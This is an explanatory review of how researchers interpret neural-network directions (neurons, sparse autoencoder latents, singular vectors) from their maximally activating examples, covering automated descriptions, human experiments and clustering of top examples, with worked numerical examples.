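# Interpreting a direction in a neural network from its maximally activating examples

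## Directions, activations and the inputs that maximise them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of unlabelled numbers. One of the oldest ways to work out what they represent is to choose a single quantity inside the network, run many inputs through the network, and look for what the inputs with the highest values of that quantity share. Researchers call these inputs top-activating or maximally activating examples. If the top ten sentences all concern cooking, for example, the quantity may measure cooking. The method is very widely used, but researchers disagree about how far such conclusions are justified.

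### Activation along a direction

For an input x, a given layer of the network produces a list of N numbers, g(x). This list is a point in an N-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction is a vector v in that space, also a list of N numbers. The activation of x along v is the dot product of g(x) and v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

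f(x) = v · g(x) = v₁g₁(x) + v₂g₂(x) + … + v_N g_N(x)

In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a layer of three neurons by hand. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron multiplies these by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.67. The second neuron gets 1.57. The third gets a negative sum, which the layer's activation function (a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) turns into 0. The table labels this input A, adds two invented inputs, B and C, and gives the activation of all three along the second neuron's axis and along a mixture of the first two neurons.

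| Input | g(x) | Along neuron 2, v = (0, 1, 0) | Along a mixture, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.67, 1.57, 0) | 1.57 | 1.66 |
| B | (2.00, 0.10, 1.50) | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| C | (1.80, 1.10, 0) | 1.10 | 1.96 |

Input A ranks first along the neuron's axis and input C ranks first along the mixture, although the network is the same. Doubling v would double every activation without changing the order. Any vector puts the dataset in some order, so there is always a top ten to look at, whether or not v means anything.

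What counts as one input varies. A language model produces a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a top-activating example is often a single token shown with the text around it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) instead represented each sentence with one vector of 768 numbers in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. In image networks, a layer usually has an output at every position in the picture, and researchers commonly average over the positions to get one vector per image.

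### Kinds of direction, and why they have no labels

The simplest direction is a neuron. Its vector has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the dot product returns that neuron's output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of this network is a latent. In the common ReLU version, the activation of latent i is

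aᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (g(x) − b) + cᵢ)

where training sets the vector wᵢ, the centring vector b and the offset cᵢ. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises the sum of the latents' activations, which keeps most latents at zero on any one input. A latent's activation is therefore a dot product with a shift and a cut-off, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) accordingly treats direction, bias and activation function together as what determines the activating inputs. Each latent also has a second vector, which the SAE adds back in when it rebuilds the activation. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses "feature direction" for this second vector, so the direction that decides which inputs come top and the direction that carries the name need not be identical.

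Singular vectors are the perpendicular directions that singular value decomposition finds in a matrix of activation vectors from many inputs, ordered by how much of the activations' total size lies along each. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, list other algorithms for finding candidate directions, including principal component analysis, sparse coding and k-means.

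A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change what the model does. It can be an SAE direction or the difference between two activation vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions a gender direction, which is the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". A random vector has entries drawn by chance. It is useful as a control because nobody expects it to represent anything in particular.

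The gender direction has a known meaning because a person chose the words used to construct it. Most directions have no meaning assigned in advance, because training adjusts a network's numbers until its outputs improve and never ties a vector to a word. SAE training likewise rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. *DECODE* (2026) puts the typical SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 latents and notes that there is no ground-truth explanation for any of them. In some layers even the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could apply a random linear transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with completely different axes.

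### Superposition and polysemanticity

Some neurons stand for one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons a less natural unit to interpret. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, distinguish polysemantic neurons from multifaceted ones, which respond to several varieties of one broader concept. Another neuron in *Feature Visualization*, which responds to many kinds of ball, is multifaceted. People can classify the same neuron differently, because whether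 its inputs share a broader concept is a matter of judgement.

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in a two-dimensional space. If the colours' directions are 120 degrees apart, with red at (0.87, 0.5), green at (−0.87, 0.5) and blue at (0, −1), a purely red input has activation 1 along the red direction and −0.5 along the other two. Setting negative activations to zero removes this interference. The second neuron, whose axis is (0, 1), has activation 0.5 for both red and green. Its strongest examples would therefore be a mix of red and green things, while the strongest examples for the red direction would all be red.

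This arrangement makes features interfere with each other. If an input is both red and green, the activation along each of those two directions drops from 1 to 0.5. This is tolerable when features seldom occur together, which is why sparsity matters so much in the theory. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it represented more than two, with some interference. Evidence from toy networks need not carry over to large ones, but Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found clean examples in full-scale language models of both superposition and neurons devoted to a single feature.

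The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. If a network represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), some neurons must respond to more than one feature (polysemanticity). But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, if two features are at right angles in a two-dimensional space but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features.

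Either way, it made sense to look for directions that don't line up with individual neurons. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) sets out the assumption behind this, the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation vector is a constant plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature, with only a few strengths above zero. On that assumption, the right directions exist and the problem is to find them. In *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in this way. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always occur together in the data, no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

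### Finding inputs and generating them

One way to get an input with a high activation is to compute f(x) for every item in a dataset and sort the results. The other is to build the input. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, started from an image of random pixels, calculated how the activation would change with each pixel, moved all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised it, and repeated this until the activation stopped growing. They held the overall magnitude of the pixel values fixed, because brighter pixels could otherwise increase the activation without limit. Nine different random starts mostly led to the same picture.

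Olah and colleagues favour generation because it separates what causes an activation from what accompanies the cause in a particular dataset. They acknowledge that the unconstrained procedure produces noisy patterns that no photograph contains, and that constraints that make the images look natural let the misleading correlations back in. It also tends to yield one extreme example, whereas a dataset offers varied examples across a range of activations. Another concern is that image networks process generated pictures largely along different paths from natural ones, as *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) found.

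Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether generated or found images better help people predict what activates part of an image network. Participants studied reference images for one part and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with generated references and 92% with found ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The experimenters made the task easier by drawing the two photographs from opposite extremes of the activation range, so the scores are weak evidence of how well people can predict intermediate activations.

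Generating inputs is even harder for text, because a word can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel can. Unconstrained optimisation usually produces gibberish made of mixed scripts and word fragments. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) presents a method that works better, but describes dataset search as the standard approach. Running a large corpus through a model takes a lot of compute, but a single pass covers thousands of directions.

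### From image networks to language models

The practice predates the language models on which researchers now mostly use it. In 2009, before turning to optimisation, Erhan and colleagues considered taking the training or test images with the highest activation. They saw difficulties in deciding how many images to keep and in establishing what those images have in common. They added that perhaps only part of each image causes the high activation, and that this is hard to determine by inspection.

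Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, displayed the nine strongest activations for each feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces as it moves across an image. Beside each image patch they put a projection of the activation back into pixels, which showed what part of the patch was responsible. One set of nine patches seemed to have little in common until the projections highlighted the grass in the background. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote a formula for finding the image in a held-out set whose activations have the largest dot product with v. They applied it to neurons and to random directions, and the images for random directions looked just as meaningful. By 2017 Olah and colleagues described neurons as merely the basis vectors of activation space and asked whether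 they were the right unit to study.

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the same search to sentences and had people read the top ten for each direction. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that modern SAEs have between 100,000 and 10 million latents per model, far too many for people to interpret this way. Instead, software usually collects the tokens that activate each latent most strongly, along with their surrounding text, and a language model writes a short description of what they share.

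### Measuring which examples are alike

Top-activating examples may form one group or several. We cannot tell which from their activations along v alone, because two vectors g(x) can have the same dot product with v and differ greatly in every other direction. Researchers therefore compare the full vectors.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their components. In the table above, A and C are 1.22 apart, B and C 1.81, and A and B 2.49. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposites. The dot product and cosine similarity can rank inputs differently. Along the mixed direction, C has the highest dot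 product, partly because its vector is longer, but A has the higher cosine similarity, 0.97 against 0.93.

Clustering sorts points into groups whose members lie closer to one another than to everything else. With a cut-off distance of 1.5, A and C form a cluster and B stays on its own. A large enough cut-off would put all three together, so the number of clusters depends partly on the cut-off someone chooses. The average of a cluster's points, called its centroid, is also a vector and can serve as a new direction. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) use Euclidean distance to form the clusters and cosine similarity to check how well the images in a cluster align with the direction obtained from it.

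### What a shared pattern might show

Bolukbasi and colleagues began with the common intuition that a pattern shared by the strongest examples indicates what the neuron has learned to detect. That intuition combines several claims. The pattern describes the ten inputs examined, which is uncontroversial. It might also describe what the direction picks out in other datasets, the many inputs that activate it only moderately, or how the rest of the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this last claim as a separate causal question, which remains open even after a description has held up on other texts. The disagreement over the method is about which of these claims a shared pattern among the strongest examples justifies.

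## The case for reading a direction from its strongest examples

To find a direction's strongest examples, researchers make several choices that can change the result, and these choices are roughly the same for sentences and photographs. They choose which collection of inputs (corpus) to use, how to reduce the activations at many tokens or image patches to one number per input, how many inputs to keep, and how to handle near-duplicates. They then mark the parts of each input that activated the direction and name the common theme.

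### Collecting the examples

A direction's strongest examples can only come from the corpus searched. A direction that represents legal Latin will have no good examples in a corpus of recipes, and its top ten will show something else. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how often a corpus lacks the right inputs. They ran 10 million tokens of general text through Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded the activations of SAEs with 131,000 latents per layer. On average, 15% of the latents never activated. That fell to 1% with text closer to the model's training data, and to 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs. So a latent that seems dead may activate on different text or longer stretches.

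The next choice is how to turn each input's many activations into one number. The usual options are the maximum and the mean over all the tokens or patches, and they can rank inputs differently. Here are invented activations for two texts of six tokens each.

| Text | Activation at each token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Q | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

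P ranks first by the maximum and Q ranks first by the mean. The maximum suits a direction that picks out a particular word, because one strongly activating token is enough to put a text at the top. The mean favours texts with moderate activation throughout, which might suit a direction for a language or a genre. The mean also depends on length, so adding six tokens with zero activation to Q would halve its mean to 1.75 and leave its maximum at 4.

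Work on language models mostly ranks texts by their maximum activation. Work on images uses both the maximum and the average, sometimes within one paper. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) picked the top ten images for each latent by the average over patches, but used the maximum over patches for other measurements that needed one activation per image. An average would tend to favour images filled by something like grass or sky, while a maximum can select an image because of one small object. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules on a different task, predicting a text's category from a few latents, and found the average slightly more accurate. There is no reason to expect one rule to be best for every direction.

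Researchers then keep the top k inputs, usually few enough to read in one sitting. Nine is common for images, and five to forty for texts. Duplicates can fill most of those places without adding evidence. The same software licence or news story may occur hundreds of times in a web corpus, and its copies rank next to one another because they have nearly the same activation. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) split their corpus into sentences and deleted duplicates before ranking. They also dropped the shortest and longest 5% of sentences and those made up only of numbers or symbols. Deleting exact copies still leaves sentences that differ only in a date or a name. Removing those requires a similarity threshold, and a strict one may also remove real variation.

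For text, researchers must also choose how much of the surrounding passage to show. Paulo and colleagues cut each example to 32 tokens and expected this to produce poor descriptions of latents that depend on longer passages. Showing too much can also mislead. The language models in these studies process text from left to right, so the activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. A theme that appears only after the token can't have caused the activation. Puri and colleagues warned about this in the instructions for the language model that wrote their descriptions.

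Marking the active parts narrows the search. For text, this usually means brackets around the active tokens or a list of their activations, and Puri and colleagues found little difference between the two. For images, it means a heatmap or a box. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that latents became much easier to interpret when the display included the most active patch and the image's class. (A vision transformer divides a picture into a grid of square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.)

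However, a highlight shows where the activation occurred, and the cause may be elsewhere in the text. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a unit whose highlighted words had no clear general pattern. They traced which earlier tokens had contributed to the activation and found that each highlighted word named something that the text had already mentioned or had marked with a word like "the", "this" or "former".

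The last step is to name the theme. Any ten texts have something in common, so it helps to allow "no theme" as an answer. Puri and colleagues told their language model to report when it found no concept rather than force one.

### Letting a language model write the description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activation at any single token, and gave GPT-4 those excerpts along with the activation at every token. This produced descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary under the same title that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly as predictions of the neurons' activations, and that GPT-4 wrote worse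 descriptions than people did. For SAE latents, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by two newer models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about as well as human ones.

Later pipelines kept the basic design but changed which examples the language model receives.

| Pipeline | Selection rule |
|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | The 5 examples with the highest activations |
| MaxAct*, from Puri and colleagues | 15 examples at random from the top 1,000 (5 and 50 in other runs) |
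| Karvonen and colleagues | The top examples, plus others drawn with probability proportional to activation |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 examples, from the top only, at random from all activating examples, or evenly from each tenth of them by strength |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | 100 examples from 20 bands of activation, with extra weight on the rarer bands |

MaxAct* is still a top-examples method, because it draws from the top 1,000 examples, which made up only about 0.001% of the corpus. Drawing from them at random keeps a few atypical inputs at the very top from determining the description. The rule in SAEBench includes weaker examples but gives stronger ones more weight, so an example with activation 8 is four times as likely to enter the sample as one with activation 2.

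How to choose examples depends partly on the kind of direction. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that top examples suit neurons, whose activations are often noisy. SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so their weak activations are more likely to be meaningful, and sampling the whole range is more useful.

Paulo and colleagues compared three selection rules on more than 500 latents. A second language model used each description to predict which texts activated the latent. Descriptions from the top examples alone were concise, specific, and the best at ruling out texts that did not activate the latent. But they missed more of the texts that activated it weakly, and their average accuracy was lower. Random sampling covered a wider range of texts, sometimes at the expense of the strongest ones. Sampling evenly from each tenth scored about the same as random sampling, though it sometimes produced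 descriptions too broad to be useful.

The test set contained ten texts from each tenth of the activation range, so it counted the weakest activations as heavily as the strongest. That is a reasonable way to test a description meant to cover everything a latent responds to, but it is less clearly fair for someone who only wants to know what the latent responds to most.

The number of examples seems to matter less than the model used to interpret them. Puri and colleagues measured how reliably new texts written from a description activated the latent, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using 50 examples instead of 5 raised the average score from 0.56 to 0.60. Replacing Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, with GPT-4o raised it from 0.39 to 0.61.

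Images need an extra step if the describing model works from text. Chiaburu and colleagues divided each image into a grid, had a captioning model describe every square, and gave a language model the captions and activations for five of the top ten images. They found that how finely they divided the images strongly influences the quality of the descriptions. The describing model never receives the images, so it can't describe a pattern that the captions leave out.

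### Arguments for the method

An important advantage of real inputs is that nobody has to guess the concepts in advance. Network Dissection, an early alternative for image networks, compares each unit's activations with images whose pixels people have labelled with named concepts. As Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), it can only find concepts on its list. Methods that use a vision-language model to match images to a fixed vocabulary have the same problem.

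Networks represent things that few people would think to list. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers labelled about 6,600 SAE latents by hand. One responds to L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the grid of image patches, and stays at zero when the same corner is split across several patches. Others respond to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. With some effort, a person can recognise these features from examples without having expected them.

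There is also a statistical argument for starting with the strongest examples. Suppose one input in 1,000 contains a concept that adds 5 to the activation along a direction, and everything else in the input contributes random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An input with an activation of 3 has only about a 1% chance of containing the concept. At an activation of 4 the chance is 64%, and at 5 it is 99.6%. A reader would therefore find the concept in almost all of the strongest examples but very rarely in inputs from the middle of the range.

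The calculation assumes that there is only one concept and that it raises the activation a lot. Puri and colleagues build a similar assumption into their tests and call it strong. If a direction responds to two concepts, and one adds 8 to the activation while the other adds 5, the top ten examples might show only the one that adds 8.

The third argument is low cost. Puri and colleagues needed 185 hours of GPU time to find the strongest examples for all 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, or 77 cents per thousand neurons at a dollar per GPU-hour. SAE latents cost more, about $32 per thousand for an SAE with 16,384 latents, because the software processed one layer at a time and spread the cost over fewer directions. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions at $200 per million latents.

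Involving people is far more expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, estimated that testing people's understanding of all roughly 7,000 units in one small image network would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Human experiments have therefore covered only a small sample of directions, but they provide some of the most direct evidence on whether people learn anything from the examples.

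### What people learn from the examples

In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who had studied the photographs that most strongly activated a unit in a network could usually pick out another that activated it strongly. This doesn't show that they knew what in the photographs the unit responded to. A person might think a unit responds to dogs' faces when it responds only to their eyes, and still choose correctly every time.

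Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that separates the two. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in the image network GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and made two copies. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knew that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are still visible.

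There were five groups of 50 online participants. Four of the groups studied nine reference images before choosing, and the fifth saw none.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Strongest dataset photographs | 67% |
| Synthetic images | 67% (68% in the paper's abstract) |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% |
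| None | 60% |

The only statistically significant differences were between the group with no references and the rest. This counts against Olah and colleagues' argument that synthetic images are better at isolating the cause of an activation. But the result is weak support for photographs too, since they improved accuracy by 7 percentage points and a person could get 63% without references by choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 73% with photographs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. One limitation of the test is that a square of fixed size may not fit neatly over the part of the image that matters.

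The 2023 study returned to the easier task of picking which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly, and tested whether units in larger and newer networks are easier for people to understand. It covered 767 units in nine image networks with 7 million to 89 million parameters. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part. For each choice, they saw nine of the images that activate the unit most strongly and nine of those that activate it least.

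People were right about 80% of the time with photographs, whichever network the unit came from. Neither bigger networks nor more training data helped, and the two newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network tested with both.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same reference images but taking the two test images from less extreme parts of the range. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the stronger test image was at the 99th percentile, meaning it activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset did. The units people did best on in the easier version were not reliably the ones they did best on in the harder version. People seem to learn from the strongest examples how to recognise other very strong examples, but much less about the rest of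 the range.

Even the 80% figure probably overstates what people learned. Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the same networks, but replaced the strongest reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because the weakest images let them rule out one of the options. The 2023 study had put ResNet-50 ahead, at 83% to 80%, but the vision transformer is further above its new baseline, by 27 points to ResNet-50's 23. The 92% that Borowski and colleagues reported comes from the same kind of task, so 50% is too low a baseline for it as well. The occlusion experiment largely avoids this problem because it measured how people did with no reference images.

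Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. They studied SAE latents from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw nine strongly activating photographs, heatmaps of where the latent was active in each, and one synthetic image. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active. A click on a spot of average activation scored 50, and a click on the peak scored 100. The typical score ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the network.

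This is better evidence for the method than the earlier results, because participants could apply what they had learned to a new picture and say where the latent would be active, with no second picture to compare. But the cases were favourable. The researchers chose latents that mattered to the network's classification of particular images, and left out those active on more than 10% of patches. Participants also had heatmaps and a synthetic image, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with the photographs alone.

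The results on scale were similar to those from 2023, although the earlier study tested individual units rather than SAE latents. The four networks trained as general-purpose models all scored below a network of the same size trained on labelled images. Polysemantic neurons are therefore unlikely to be the only reason newer networks were no easier to interpret.

Other participants wrote a short description of what each latent represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model from Meta, with ratings averaging 3.68. Yet of the six networks, DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task and the least agreement between different people's descriptions of the same latent. This is a problem for studies that measure only whether examples look interpretable. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement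 model*, for example, both the researchers and 16 non-experts rated SAE latents as more interpretable than neurons in every layer, without knowing which was which. Those ratings show that people could see a theme more often in the latents' examples, but they don't show whether the theme was correct.

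## The case for sorting the strongest examples first: clustering in image models

Some sets of strongest examples have no single theme. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines models that take both images and text, and shows a neuron that responds to people in some of its top 50 images and to a bracket in others. Another neuron responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. A single description of such a set will probably cover only the larger group, or be so vague that it also fits many other inputs. Some researchers therefore group similar examples first and name each group separately.

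### Turning one neuron into several vectors

O'Mahony and colleagues developed a procedure that does this and also produces a new direction for each group. They used Inception V3, an image classifier, and studied a layer near its end with 2,048 neurons. Their dataset had 130 random images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron, they did the following:

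1. They took the 100 images with the highest activation and recorded the full activation vector for each one.
2. They grouped these vectors by agglomerative clustering. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters until the next merge would exceed a chosen distance threshold. The result gives the number of clusters.
3. They clustered the same vectors again by k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing.
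4. They removed outliers, meaning images unlike the rest of their cluster, and then dropped any cluster with fewer than five images.
5. They averaged the remaining vectors in each cluster and scaled the average to length 1. They call the result a concept vector.

The second round of clustering is there because k-means provides a centre for each cluster, which makes outliers easy to find.

Neuron 35 was their main example. With a threshold of 15, its top images formed three clusters: apples, sports scenes, and images dominated by a net-like pattern. They discarded the third cluster because it had fewer than five images. They then ranked the dataset along each of the two remaining vectors, and got one set of apples and one of sports scenes. Generated images were consistent with this split. The image for the apple vector had round shapes with a dip at the stem, and the one for the sports vector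 had large green areas like pitches, while the image for the neuron itself was unrecognisable.

Other neurons responded to both peacocks and vans, or to both toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. The examples for Neuron 16, which responds to many kinds of elliptical shapes, formed only one cluster.

Eight people, three of them experts in the field, then answered ten questions about concept vectors from the first eight neurons. In four questions they had to find the image that came from a different concept vector, and everyone was right every time. In another four they judged whether a given label fitted a set of images, and they said it did 97% of the time. The one objection was to the label "curvy", which an expert wanted to change to "sinusoidal". In the last two questions they wrote labels themselves.

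These results suggest that the new vectors have recognisable themes, but the perfect score comes from only four sets of images. The test also didn't show whether the neuron needed splitting, because people can easily tell two kinds of photograph apart even if the network treats them the same.

### A worked example

Here are four invented inputs to a layer of three neurons. All four activate the first neuron strongly.

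| Input | g(x) | Along neuron 1 | Along u | Along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (9, 6, 0) | 9.0 | 10.81 | 7.51 |
| F | (8.5, 6.5, 0.5) | 8.5 | 10.70 | 7.39 |
| G | (9, 0, 6) | 9.0 | 7.46 | 10.81 |
| H | (8.6, 0.4, 6.2) | 8.6 | 7.37 | 10.61 |

The inputs nearly tie on neuron 1, so a list sorted by its activation would mix E and F with G and H. Their full vectors are easy to separate, because E and F are 0.87 apart, G and H are 0.60 apart, and every distance between the two pairs is at least 8.3.

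O'Mahony and colleagues decided which clusters to merge by Ward linkage, which chooses the merge that adds least to the spread within clusters. In its standard form, two clusters with m and n members merge at a height of

√(2mn / (m + n)) × the distance between their centroids

For two single points this is the distance between them, so G and H merge at 0.60, and E and F merge at 0.87. The centroids of the two pairs are (8.75, 6.25, 0.25) and (8.8, 0.2, 6.1), which are 8.42 apart, so the pairs merge at √2 × 8.42 = 11.9. Any threshold between 0.87 and 11.9 gives two clusters.

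Dividing each centroid by its length gives the two concept vectors:

u = (0.81, 0.58, 0.02) and v = (0.82, 0.02, 0.57)

These separate the pairs cleanly, as the last two columns of the table show. But the cosine similarity of u and v is 0.69, so the vectors are far from orthogonal. Almost all of that similarity (0.67) comes from the first component, which is large in every centroid because every input was chosen for activating neuron 1 strongly. Without that component, the similarity would be 0.07.

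As a result, E still has an activation of 7.51 along v, about 70% of its activation along u. A high activation along a concept vector is therefore not enough to show that the concept is present, and you also need to know the activations of other inputs along that vector.

The new vectors can also pick out inputs that only weakly activate the original neuron. For example, the input (3, 15, 0) has an activation of only 3 on neuron 1 but 11.16 along u, higher than both E and F. So u describes a pattern across the whole layer, and its strongest examples may not contain anything that neuron 1 responds to.

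The example also shows why one of the paper's checks is weak. O'Mahony and colleagues report that the images in a cluster have a much higher cosine similarity with the concept vector than with the neuron's axis (over 0.99 and 0.83 for E). We should expect this whether or not the cluster means anything, because the vector is an average of those same images.

### Starting from directions that affect the output

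In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) applied the same clustering to singular vectors rather than neurons, again mainly in Inception V3. They ranked the vectors by their effect on the network's output, because a vector that comes high in the usual order can still have little effect.

For a class such as "zebra", they calculated the gradient of the class's output, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each activation. The score of singular vector uⱼ on an image x is

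sⱼ(x) = (uⱼ · gradient) × (uⱼ · g(x))

This is large only if the image has a high activation along the vector and the output is also sensitive to it. They then compared images of the class with all other images:

zⱼ = (average score in the class − average score outside it) / standard deviation outside it

They kept the vectors with the highest z for each class, took the images with the highest activations along each one, and clustered them as before.

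For the class "police van", the singular vector ranked highest by effect on the output responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs, so ranking alone had not isolated one concept. Clustering split it into one vector for the graphics on the vehicle and another for dog fur. It split another singular vector into separate vectors for babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

Most singular vectors in the layer produced only one cluster, while many neurons produced two or more. Graziani and colleagues take this to mean that singular vectors are a better starting point than neurons. A drawback of splitting is that the new vectors are generally no longer at right angles to one another, for the reason shown in the worked example.

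In their human test, thirty people found the odd one out among five image segments 88% of the time, over ten questions, and agreed with one another's labels more than 91% of the time. This is better evidence than the test with eight people, but it also measures only whether the groups look coherent.

The researchers also looked for anomalous training images by flagging those with unusually high or low activations along the singular vectors. The flagged images included a drawing of a weasel that the network classified as a comic book, a blurry safety pin, and a picture labelled "shovel" that could equally be labelled "lawn mower".

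These are useful things to find in a dataset, but the advantage over chance was small. The network classified 90% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 93% of the rest and 92% of those flagged using random directions. The paper gives contradictory figures for how many images the procedure flagged. The procedure used the singular vectors before clustering, so the result is not evidence that splitting them helps.

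### Grouping by content or by cause

An activation vector reflects everything in a picture, including things the neuron under study doesn't respond to. Suppose that in the worked example neuron 1 responds to dogs, neuron 2 to grass and neuron 3 to water. The two clusters are then dogs on grass and dogs by the sea, even though neuron 1 responds to only one concept. The numbers would be exactly the same if neuron 1 responded to two unrelated things.

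In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found cases of this problem. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images had quite different activation vectors because some also contained aeroplanes or boats. For other neurons, many of the top images came from one ImageNet class, such as custard apples. Images from that class formed one cluster, and the remaining images formed the other.

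Their solution was to cluster the causes of the activation. For each of a neuron's top 100 images, they calculated how much each neuron in the layer below had contributed:

contribution of lower neuron i = its activation × the change in the upper neuron's activation per unit change in i

If the same lower neurons activate the dog neuron for a dog on grass and a dog by the sea, the two images have similar contribution vectors and fall in the same cluster. If a neuron responds to apples through one set of lower neurons and to pitches through another, those images fall in different clusters.

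Dreyer and colleagues compared clustering by contributions with clustering by activations on three sizes of ResNet, another family of image classifiers. They cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron, then used CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and text in a shared space, to measure how similar the crops were. Contributions gave better-separated clusters in all three networks and for every number of clusters from two to five. For a few neurons, though, a single class, such as lacewings or buckeyes, still dominated the result.

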